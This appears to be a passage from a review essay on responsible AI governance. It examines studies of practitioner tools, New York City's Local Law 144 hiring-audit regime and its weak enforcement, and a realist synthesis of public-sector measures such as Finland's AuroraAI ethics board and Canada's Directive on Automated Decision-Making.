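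One participant, who worked on software that writes code, said of responsible AI at the start, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." The participant spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the sticky stories, the participant called one of them very implausible, but then conceded that a model could work less well on code from non-English projects and admitted not having known that such problems fell under responsible AI. The participant's understanding changed, though perhaps not their motivation. A short lesson with good examples from code generation might have had the same effect.

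Nahar and colleagues sorted the participants into five profiles, with different responses to the stories.

| Profile | People | Attitude at the start | Response to the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors | 2 | Dismissed RAI as hype or irrelevant | Both read sticky stories and came to accept risks they had overlooked |
| Indifferents | 6 | Called RAI important but did little about it | Four with sticky stories made concrete plans; two with baseline stories barely engaged |
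| Followers | 7 | Complied because their employer required it | Four with sticky stories reflected on gaps in their work; three with baseline stories listed superficial harms |
| Learners | 9 | Knew little about RAI | Those with sticky stories seemed to learn more |
| Champions | 5 | Already promoted RAI | Little difference between the two kinds of story |

A realist would expect such variation, but the groups are tiny. In a revised version of the paper, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that the first author derived the profiles from session notes and logs. Knowing how people had responded could easily have influenced how the author classified them.

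It is even less certain whether any change lasted. Two months later, the researchers asked participants what they had done since, and nine replied. The six from the sticky group described changes such as recruiting a more diverse set of people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. The three from the baseline group reported vaguer intentions or no change. People who had acted on the session were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified the changes. Stricter labelling may also just be ordinary quality control.

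The test shows that the stories changed what people did during a supervised hour, and the comments suggest that some participants were also thinking differently. It doesn't show a lasting change in how they reason at work. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between employers explain the result, but everyone took part away from the pressures of an ordinary working day. A data scientist with a client deadline might well skip an exercise that takes twice as long. Nahar and colleagues say it is unclear what their tool can achieve in companies that reward speed. They hope that developers who have changed their minds will persuade their managers, and they expect people to grow numb to extreme stories if they see them regularly.

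### How designers and managers use Google's guidebook

People's jobs also affect how they use a tool. The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from Google's PAIR research group, advises user experience (UX) professionals and product managers on matters such as explaining an AI system's output, collecting feedback and handling errors. It contains little about fairness, so it counts as a responsible AI tool only in a broad sense. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people who had used the guidebook, from 23 teams in 14 organisations.

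Design and product managers treated the guidebook as a strategic resource. They built courses and talks from it, and one ran a workshop to get engineers and data scientists thinking about users. More junior designers and researchers used it to solve particular problems or win arguments. One UX researcher recalled data scientists asking how far an interview study's findings could be generalised, and was glad to be able to cite the guidebook in reply. A product manager said that without such principles a recommendation could sound like personal preference. These people valued the guidebook partly because it gave them authority with sceptical colleagues, as participants in the study by Madaio, Stark and colleagues hoped a checklist would.

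Most of the people interviewed did not use the chapter on collecting and evaluating data. Of the 20 who were not in lead roles, only three had helped to collect the original training data. Most participants worked with models that had already been trained, so they had no decisions to apply the advice to. One designer said that projects often arrived with machine learning already built in, which left little chance to ask whether the product needed it. A more vivid story would not help someone in that position, because they lack influence over the decision.

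One remedy is to sort advice by job. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) describes a tool with separate lists for designers, for engineers or researchers, and for managers or executives at each of three stages of a project. This spares people some advice meant for others. However, an engineer who is sure that a project raises no concerns would still have 58 guidelines to dismiss (20 for development, 18 for deployment and 20 for use).

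Yildirim and colleagues noticed no difference between the 16 participants who worked at Google and the 15 who worked elsewhere. A person's role might matter more than their employer, but the sample isn't enough to establish this. All the participants had used the guidebook, so the study compares ways of using it and doesn't explain why other people never do. The sample also included no engineers or data scientists, the groups that ignored the templates in the fieldwork by Nahar and colleagues. Google funded the study, and two of the researchers had helped to develop Google's guidelines, although neither of them conducted the interviews.

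### The limits of studying one organisation

The fieldwork shows that templates, training and attentive governance staff are not always enough, since one organisation had all three and still got little use out of them. It can't establish how common this is, though Nahar and colleagues say they have heard similar accounts informally from colleagues elsewhere. The organisation may be unusual, because it worked for clients, left much of the RAI work effectively optional, and had sought help from outside researchers. The data scientists all worked under these conditions, so the researchers could not tell which conditions mattered.

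The seven "followers" in the later test worked for employers that required RAI assessments, and they often found the process bureaucratic. Their experience suggests that a similar rule at the partner organisation might have led people to fill in the templates without thinking any harder. But the researchers met these seven as individual volunteers and did not observe their colleagues or managers.

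Researchers could learn more by giving the same stories to teams in several organisations, only some of which require assessments or allow time for them. If the stories led to changes in AI systems only where managers allowed time for assessments, changing people's minds would not be enough. If the stories worked just as well under tight deadlines, the data scientists' disbelief would look like the main obstacle. Realists disagree, however, about how well such trials suit their method.

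## Bias audits required of employers in New York City

The data scientists in the fieldwork by Nahar and colleagues could skip their employer's templates without consequence. New York City, by contrast, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The City Council passed this rule, known as Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. No other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial systems before. Employers must also post the results online, but researchers who looked found very few audits and could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law.

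### Which tools the law covers

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains which software is covered. The tool must use AI, machine learning or similar statistical methods, and must "substantially assist" or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law covers screening as well as the final choice, so a program that ranks applications before a recruiter reads them may fall under it. A program that searches a database of CVs for people to approach is not covered, because those people have not applied. The job must be attached to an office in the city, even if the work is remote.

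No product on the market seems to replace human judgement in hiring entirely, so whether the law applies usually depends on the words "substantially assist". Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion people reached in another way. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview would therefore be exempt.

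Whether the law applies depends on how an employer uses a tool rather than on the tool itself. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that two employers could run identical software and only one of them be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

### What the audit calculates

The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. The employer decides whether the audit also covers age and disability. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who go forward. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided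 by that of the group with the highest rate.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is:

0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

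The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, or link to one. The summary gives the rates and ratios, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but the law does not specify whether one violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

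### How many employers have posted an audit

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and then emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

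| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vacancy in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no vacancy there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The 5% who posted an audit may overstate the rate among employers of this kind, because the researchers added employers they had found in an earlier search for audits. However, some documents were posted but very hard to find. Students who failed to find an audit had clicked through 19 pages on average, and the emails brought in two audits that everyone had overlooked. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants by email.

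Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders find no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the law required any. They therefore decline to conclude that 95% of these employers ignored the law. They can count employers that have complied, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

A longer search did not solve this problem. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, according to an industry report they cite, but a company can do so without using it to score or reject applicants.

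Some of the posted audits reveal little about the tool. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few real records, and in some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Several companies that used HireVue's tools posted results that seem to come from the same analysis. The law lets employers pool their data, so a reader often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the company that posted it.

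Missing information is a more common weakness. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. If the example above had included 20 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them women, and the tool had rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall to 40 out of 120 and the impact ratio to 0.67. If the tool had advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. An employer can therefore meet the requirement to publish an audit even if the audit doesn't show whether its tool is fair.

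### What auditors say about their clients

Auditors see some of what employers' websites don't show. Between July and December 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors, lawyers and consultants, for *Auditing Work* (2024). Many complained that employers had too much freedom to decide whether a tool was covered. Those who knew how the law came about blamed lobbying by large employers and software vendors for narrowing the definition of a covered tool. In the last round of public comments on the city's rules, civil society groups had warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt, while industry groups wanted to keep it. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side, so they were not neutral in this dispute.

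Even employers that accepted the law applied to them had trouble complying. Most lease their hiring software, and the vendor holds much of the data an auditor needs. The law puts no duty on the vendor, largely because the city has no authority over companies based elsewhere. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Some audit clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible. One had assumed that half of its applicants were women, although the city's guidance forbids auditors from using inferred data.

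Wright and colleagues also report from the same interviews that several auditors had clients who paid to have a tool covered by the law audited and then declined to post the results. These employers had their software checked, but their websites look the same as those of companies that have never heard of the law.

The interviews also suggest that audits can have benefits the law did not aim for. One auditor described clients going through something like the stages of grief, from insisting they must have sent the wrong data to accepting the result. Another said that having a document about the system helped ordinary staff see that they were entitled to an opinion on how their company used AI. Both sell services to such companies and may remember their successes best. The mechanism is still plausible, and it could operate whether or not the employer posts the audit.

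### Enforcement before and after 2025

The city has mostly relied on complaints to learn of violations, and it has received very few. The low number is weak evidence that employers comply, because the department asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, and an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had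 found one problem in the published material of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department made little use of the city's own technical experts when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

These findings change how we should read the low number of audits. Earlier research on technology companies suggested that regulation leads managers to require responsible AI tools where they expect scrutiny. Employers in New York had a law but little scrutiny, so "regulated" is too crude a description of their context. An employer that posted nothing in 2024 was unlikely to be caught, and managers who understood this would have reasoned differently from managers who believed the threat of a daily fine.

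The risk may now be growing. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, reports that the mayor has given Levine more money and staff, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

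Law firms have an interest in making the danger sound serious. The department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Employers' duties under Local Law 144 had not changed when Cunningham and Witt described them in August 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. A first well-publicised fine would probably affect employers' expectations more than a change of commissioner.

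### Four explanations for an empty page

Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a searcher might find no audit. Some are mundane. The employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the audit somewhere obscure. The four explanations below matter more for policy because each calls for a different remedy.

| Why the page is empty | Evidence so far | What would test it |
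|---|---|---|
| The employer has no covered tool. | One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but keeps them out of hiring in New York. | Software contracts and settings, which would show whether anything scores or ranks applicants for jobs in the city. |
| It has a tool but judges that the law does not apply. | Auditors describe the definition as a huge loophole. | Hiring records. If recruiters almost never advance anyone with a low score, the score probably outweighs everything else, whatever the company's lawyers concluded. |
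| It fears publishing a bad result. | Auditors report clients who paid for audits and withheld them. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. | Unpublished audits, whose ratios should be worse than the published ones. |
| It expects no enforcement. | The Comptroller found that enforcement was weak. | Dated internal advice about the risk of a fine, and a rise in postings after the city starts to penalise employers. |

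Of the 26 employers that completed a survey for Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This is the largest piece of direct evidence, but it does not distinguish between the first two explanations, because some of these employers may have no hiring software and others may have software that they consider exempt. The researchers had sent 387 emails, and employers that knew they were breaking the law had good reason not to reply. Some companies also seem to misunderstand the exemption. Students found companies stating that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

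Employers have reason to fear publishing a bad result. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* warned them that published results could expose them to discrimination lawsuits. This fear doesn't stop all employers with unfavourable results from publishing, since Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In a smaller collection, Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, which is consistent with some employers withholding bad results. The two figures are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. Fear may still stop employers with the worst results, whose audits outsiders haven't seen.

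Weak enforcement would also make employers' fear of discrimination cases a stronger reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues argue that such a case could cost an employer much more than the city's fines. But the one settlement they cite over automated hiring was for $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum fine for a year. An employer that expected to pay the full fine might decide it was safer to publish, but hiding a bad audit makes much more financial sense if the city is unlikely to notice.

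A legal guarantee that nobody could use a published audit against the employer in court would help distinguish employers that are afraid to publish from those that are indifferent. It would reassure the frightened employers and make no difference to those that had never bothered with an audit. A crackdown would be a less clear test because it would give both groups more reason to publish. Removing the words "substantially assist" would similarly put pressure on employers that rely on the exemption, but would not affect companies with no hiring software.

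Evaluators could also learn from employers that posted an audit once and then stopped. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a successor from 2024. The employers that posted the other 12 clearly knew about the law and had a tool they were willing to treat as covered. They may have dropped the tool, changed their legal advice or noticed that nobody was checking. A few may have been late, since the search ended in early November. Evaluators would probably learn more from interviewing these organisations than from checking another 400 websites.

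A new law in Connecticut may provide a further comparison from October 2027. Cunningham and Witt explain that it will require employers to tell applicants the trade name of any automated tool that is a substantial factor in an employment decision, but will not require an audit. If a company names a tool to applicants in Connecticut, uses the same tool in New York and posts no audit there, a lack of such software cannot explain the missing audit.

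### When the outcome itself is hidden

In his study of car park cameras, Tilley knew that theft had fallen in Hull, though he could not be sure why. Evaluators in New York have no such known outcome to explain. They can see which employers have posted an audit on their websites, but this may not show which employers use hiring software, have had it audited or have broken the law.

The absence of a posted audit can be a sign of success, because a company that, in response to the law, keeps automated tools out of its New York hiring has no audit to post. Applicants may not be better off, however, since the people who now read their applications may be more biased than the software was, and no law requires employers to audit them.

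Since more searches of the same kind would not solve this problem, a realist evaluator would do better to start with a single tool and a vendor's list of the New York employers that lease it. That would hold the software constant and supply the missing total. The evaluator could then ask each employer how its recruiters use the scores, what its lawyers advised and whether it had commissioned an audit. Vendors that were reluctant to share data with their customers' auditors are unlikely to give such a list to a researcher. The city may have a better chance if its inspectors conduct the interviews and demonstrations that the department has promised.

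## Audits, impact assessments and ethics boards in public bodies

None of the studies of fairness toolkits, company templates or hiring audits used the realist method, but researchers have used it in the public sector. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) is a realist synthesis, a literature review that applies the method to published studies. It examines why similar measures for responsible AI, such as audits and ethics boards, succeed in some public bodies and fail in others.

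They conclude that a measure tends to work if the organisation builds it into its roles and routines, and otherwise tends to become a formality. This is plausible and fits what researchers saw in private companies, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Their main example of a useful ethics board seems much less successful in the original study, and many of their mechanisms describe what people did without explaining why.

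### From 1,301 records to 21 studies

In March 2024 the researchers searched Dimensions, a database of research and policy publications, for work that combined AI, ethical concerns such as fairness or privacy, and the public sector. The search found 1,301 records. After screening the abstracts by hand, they read 89 studies in full and kept 21. Each had to report empirical research on how a public organisation implemented AI and dealt with the ethical problems. Nine of the 21 cover Nordic countries, and most of the rest cover other wealthy countries. The AI systems studied include tools for child protection, policing and employment services.

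Gagua and colleagues coded the intervention, context, mechanism and outcome in each study. Pawson and Tilley's formula has no separate term for the intervention, because they treat what a programme offers as part of the mechanism. Coding it separately let Gagua and colleagues compare all the audits with one another, for example. The mechanism was then the process the intervention set off, which the researchers often had to infer because the original studies rarely stated it. They sorted the codes into types and linked them into chains. In one chain, an audit in a well-regulated agency leads staff to prepare in advance, and the agency becomes more accountable.

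| Type of measure | Examples | Number | Results recorded most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and legal | Audits, impact assessments, rules specific to AI | 12 | Transparency (3) and accountability (3), but also failures of compliance (5) |
| Internal governance | Training, ethics boards, new AI units | 25 | Transparency (12) and accountability (9), but also gaps in accountability (16) |
| Participatory | Workshops with citizens or staff, citizen panels, open data | 16 | Transparency (10) and public trust (9), but also failures of accountability (4) and fairness (4) |
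| Technological | Choices about models and data, explanation tools | 22 | Public trust (5) and privacy (4), but also failures of fairness (9) and transparency (6) |

Gagua and colleagues give the total as 75, but the four figures in their first list add up to 74. They count 24 internal governance measures in that list and 25 later, and only 25 gives the stated total. They also highlight "learning and adaptation" as one of two common mechanisms, but the table of their categories omits it and includes a "discretionary mechanism" instead.

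The most frequently cited contexts were workforce skills (33 times) and the division of roles within an organisation (23). Mechanisms included contestation and oversight, which let people challenge a system (19), and learning and adaptation (14). Greater transparency was the most common intended outcome (26) and a failure of accountability the most common unintended one (28), which suggests that public bodies find it easier to disclose information about a system than to hold anyone accountable for it.

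These figures are not success rates. The 25 internal governance measures have at least 37 results between them, so some measures must count as both a success and a failure. The figures also depend on what researchers chose to report in 21 case studies.

### Audits, assessments and explanations

Audits appear in three of the studies. In Spain and the Netherlands, where regulation was stronger and organisations had more capacity, Gagua and colleagues found "proactive compliance", meaning people adjusted to requirements in advance. The audits there supported accountability and fairness, but they also created extra work or shifted responsibility to outsiders. In a Finnish case, where responsibilities were scattered across the organisation, the audit became symbolic, letting outsiders see more without making anyone more accountable.

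This contrast is between two studies and a third, and the countries and AI systems differ as well as the regulation. Elsewhere, the synthesis cites the Dutch study as an example of a setting where people knew little about AI, so developers set the fairness priorities. Both descriptions may be right, because an organisation can have capable auditors and poorly trained front-line staff. If so, "capacity" is too broad to serve as a context, and an evaluator would have to specify whose capacity mattered and for which task.

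The three studies of impact assessments concern child protection in Denmark, children's rights in Britain and data professionals in the Dutch police. According to the synthesis, assessments improved transparency and privacy while teams were designing a system. These gains faded once the system was in use, because the organisations cared more about documentation than about acting on it.

Gagua and colleagues claim that audits and impact assessments improved transparency only where regulators enforced them and organisations made them part of their work. The two favourable studies they cite, one Spanish and one Dutch, are both about audits. Their evidence suggests that impact assessments lose force over time, but they cite no case in which such support prevented this. A simpler explanation for the decline is that a team needs the assessment to get a system approved and has no reason to open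 it again afterwards. Evaluators could test this by comparing agencies that must renew the assessment every year with agencies that complete it once.

Explanation tools show why a system produced a result. In a study of Finnish local services, municipal staff adapted these explanations for different audiences, which increased public trust. In the same study, staff without technical training who got little support could neither translate the explanations for others nor act on them. The synthesis cites three studies for helpful explanations and three for merely symbolic ones, and two studies appear in both groups.

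That overlap is not necessarily a mistake, because use of a tool can vary within one organisation, as it did with the patient register in British general practices. But the synthesis attributes the difference to training and organisational support without showing which staff had them. A manager who wanted to improve explanations would need to know whether the successful staff had more training, more time or more experience of talking to the public.

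### Finland's ethics board

The Finnish government designed its national AuroraAI programme to recommend services to people at turning points such as starting a family or retiring. Gagua and colleagues use the programme's ethics board as their main example of a board that did some good. They credit it with enabling discussion across disciplines and supporting the use of anonymised data, but note that it started too late to have much influence. They contrast it with bodies elsewhere that had no power, no means of enforcement or no support from leaders. Some of these were new AI units or other governance roles, so the comparison is not always between ethics boards.

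*Governing Ethical AI Transformation* (Leikas, Johri and colleagues, 2022) gives the original account of the board. The Finnish Ministry of Finance and its partners had been working on the concept since 2017, and the programme had officially been running for two years when it set up the board in autumn 2020. Fifteen organisations took part, including universities, ministries, charities and the Lutheran Church. The board held six themed meetings in 2020 and 2021, on subjects such as the recommendation engine, privacy law and discrimination, and wrote two reports for the programme's leaders.

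The board raised some specific and useful concerns. For example, if the system recommended mental health services too readily, it could send teenagers with ordinary troubles to clinics that already had waiting times of weeks or months. But Leikas and colleagues don't describe any change the programme made in response. Most of the concept and technical plans were already settled, and Leikas and colleagues call it "questionable" whether the board could influence the programme. They also mention open suspicions of ethics washing, the use of ethics work to improve an organisation's image.

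The claim about anonymised data also needs qualification. Early plans kept users completely anonymous, but later plans added user profiles and accounts so that the system could learn whether its recommendations had helped. The board, which defended anonymity, concluded that the idea of guaranteed anonymity had become "critically compromised".

Two other statements in the synthesis are harder to reconcile with the original. Gagua and colleagues describe AuroraAI workshops in which participants saw their suggestions shape the service. Leikas and colleagues say that Finnish public projects are supposed to involve users at every stage, but that AuroraAI had not done so. They mention a design workshop with residents, but as part of a separate study of trust in public AI services, which may explain the confusion. The synthesis also counts AuroraAI among the cases where tools helped citizens understand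 a system's recommendations, although the board was still asking how ordinary people could understand them.

AuroraAI's ethics board therefore seems to be among those that lacked authority. This matters because Gagua and colleagues use it as a favourable example in three of their four groups of measures, and they describe no other successful ethics board in as much detail.

The board still had some value. Leikas and colleagues describe it as a "learning tool" for its members, who came from very different fields. Some of the paper's authors worked for the ministry that developed the concept or for the agency that provided the board's secretary, so they had little reason to exaggerate the programme's faults but may have been generous about the board. The paper's account suggests that a board can change a system if it meets before the aims are fixed and if leaders have to respond to its recommendations,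 which is a more precise hypothesis than the synthesis offers. A board that meets later, and whose recommendations leaders can ignore, may educate its members without changing the system.

### Canada's directive in 2020 and in 2026

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated systems that help make decisions about people. Gagua and colleagues say that the directive increased transparency through proactive compliance, but that weak enforcement and a lack of organisational support "led to biased testing". They contrast Canada with Australia, which had no such framework and reacted only after a public outcry over Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts.

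For Canada, the synthesis cites Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020), *AI governance in the public sector*, which compares Canada, Poland and Finland. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so a study published that year can hardly have observed how departments complied. The Logic's *Bots in the bureaucracy* reports that the directive then "sat little-used" through the COVID-19 pandemic. Any biased testing that the study found probably took place before the directive applied, so it is little evidence of weak enforcement. The synthesis also mistakenly cites this three-country study, instead of the Australian one, for Robodebt's method, which averaged people's incomes and so overestimated what casual workers earned.

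Under the directive, officials complete a questionnaire of mostly yes-or-no or scaled questions, such as whether the system uses sensitive personal data or affects access to services. The answers produce a weighted score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. From the second level upwards, the department must arrange a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that amendments in 2023 required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review's findings before launch.

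Canadian departments have less room to declare a system exempt than employers in New York. New York's law covers hiring software only if its output outweighs or overrules other considerations. Canada's directive covers any system that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of a client's file, even if the officer makes the final decision. About 97 institutions must follow the directive, but it doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems or research projects that don't affect real clients. Departments must still judge whether a particular decision is the kind the directive covers.

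The immigration department's Chinook tool may be exempt from the directive because of its age. Officers have used it since 2018 to view condensed versions of visa applications, and the directive applies to systems from before April 2020 only if departments have significantly modified them. The department says that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions, but these points would not exempt it, because the directive is not limited to AI and covers tools that summarise information for officers.

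*SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American AI guidance to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. It is difficult to tell how many have. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) names several bodies that had completed assessments, including the federal police and the departments for transport and veterans. In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines the full register, which lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. However, 86% of the systems support internal work, and many may not need an assessment.

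As in New York, nobody outside the government knows how many systems the rule covers. But an evaluator in Canada could start from the register and ask each department why it did or didn't assess a given system. The register is less informative about daily use. Das, Tessono and colleagues found that its entries rarely explain how officials learn to interpret a system's output, and warn that such disclosure could become "a performative compliance exercise".

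Even a published assessment can be of little use to the people it concerns. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the immigration department's assessment of a system that sorts visa applications with applicants' Reddit posts. The assessment emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects, but applicants were still comparing their cases to work out how the department made its decisions. They also experienced the long wait as a harm in itself, which the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post about their visas may be unusually worried or unlucky, so their views may not be typical.

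A specialist can get more from this kind of assessment. Kaye's report, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute republished, describes an immigration lawyer who reads the assessments to understand how automated systems affect clients. In realist terms, the assessment helps someone with legal training and time to study it, but does little for an applicant abroad who only wants to know why a decision is late. Neither case shows whether completing the assessment changed the system.

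*Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the government would spend $1 billion on adopting AI while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. Departments may therefore have more systems to assess and fewer people able to assess them carefully, which matters if the skills and number of staff are as important as the synthesis suggests.

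### Three patterns across the cases

Gagua and colleagues explain the differences between public bodies by three "dynamics", which are patterns they found across several kinds of measure.

They call the first **organisational embeddedness**. An audit or training course has a lasting effect if it becomes part of people's roles and daily routines, but otherwise tends to become a formality. They think this is especially likely with AI because it is new and has few settled standards, while deadlines and public expectations push organisations towards quick fixes. They link the pattern to institutional theory, which offers a rival explanation of why organisations adopt rules for show.

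The theory risks being circular. If "embedded" means that a measure has become part of how people make decisions, embedded measures will affect decisions by definition. To test the theory, an evaluator would need a sign of embedding that doesn't depend on the result, such as a rule that a named official must reply in writing to an impact assessment before launch. If agencies with this rule altered their systems no more often than others, that would count against the theory.

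The dynamic of **power and expertise** concerns who gets to decide. Developers often defined what an audit or assessment would examine, and people who knew the service had little say. In a Danish case, a model built for finance was used in health care without being adapted. Technically confident participants also dominated some workshops meant to give others a voice. Gagua and colleagues observe that technical staff often took charge without being given the authority, because roles were unclear and nobody else understood the system well enough.

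Social workers' deference to developers comes closer to a mechanism in the realist sense, since it suggests what they are thinking. A social worker may stay silent about a model because the developer seems better qualified to judge it. To test this, an agency could give social workers a veto over the choice of data, and an evaluator could see whether they use it. If they still deferred to the developers, a lack of confidence or knowledge would explain their silence better than a lack of formal power.

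The third dynamic is **trust and transparency**. The effects of transparency depended on the context, although many ethical frameworks assume that people will trust a system more if they can see how it works. In several of the studies, staff who received information they could not interpret relied on the system too readily (automation bias), and training sometimes made this worse. Where people already trusted the organisation and could give feedback, transparency encouraged them to question the system and strengthened its legitimacy.

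The warning about automation bias draws on six studies and deserves to be taken seriously, but the encouraging findings come from only two, the AuroraAI paper and the 2020 comparison that includes Canada. The AuroraAI paper reports that the programme had not involved its users, and the comparison came too early to show how Canada's directive worked in practice. Trust also appears in the synthesis as both a condition that helps transparency succeed and a result of transparency. Both can be true, but to tell them apart, an evaluator would have to measure trust before and after the organisation disclosed anything.

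### Whether "symbolic compliance" explains anything

Because Gagua and colleagues code the measure separately, their mechanisms should describe how people reason about it. *A Realist Perspective on AI-era Public Management*, an earlier realist review of AI systems in government by Ojo, Ahmadi Zeleti and Mellouli, also treats people's interpretations as part of a mechanism. But most of the categories in Gagua and colleagues' synthesis cover only what people do. The synthesis defines symbolic compliance as "performative actions", reactive compliance as a response to a crisis, and ad hoc implementation as the inconsistent or improvised use of rules.

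Symbolic compliance explains little about why an audit changed nothing, because the term comes close to restating that staff used the audit without changing anything. It does suggest that somebody cared about appearances, but staff could produce the same empty assessment for several reasons. The reasons below are hypotheses, and each would call for a different remedy.

| What staff may be thinking | What might help |
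|---|---|
| The document will protect us if something goes wrong. | A reviewer who checks what the team changed as well as what it wrote |
| Another department is dealing with the risk. | A named person who is responsible for it |
| Nothing we write will affect the launch. | Authority to delay or stop the system |
| We don't know how to answer these questions. | Training or help from an expert |

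A manager who knew only that compliance was symbolic might order a training course, which would help with the last problem but probably not the others.

Some of the categories are better because they at least suggest why people act as they do. "Reliance" implies that people trust a system's judgement over their own, and "proactive compliance" implies that they expect a requirement and want to be ready for it. "Contestation and oversight" has a different problem. It overlaps with accountability, an outcome that the synthesis defines as "formal oversight and responsibility", so a board that questions a developer could count as either a mechanism or an outcome.

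The researchers admit that they sometimes could not tell whether a passage described a context or a mechanism, a problem realists have long argued about. They also could not always tell an unintended effect from poor implementation. They argue that realist reviewers have to use informed judgement because the studies they read seldom explain how a result came about. To limit bias, they kept notes on their reasoning, reviewed the coding together and went back to the original texts. They offer plausible explanations and do not claim to have proved any causes.

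This defence is partly reasonable, because a reviewer who recorded only the mechanisms that authors had named would have very little to record. But the more a review depends on judgement, the more readers need to be able to check it, and Gagua and colleagues don't publish the passages behind each code or report how often two people coding separately agreed. The defence also doesn't explain the discrepancies over AuroraAI, because whether a programme held workshops with its users is a question of fact rather than judgement.

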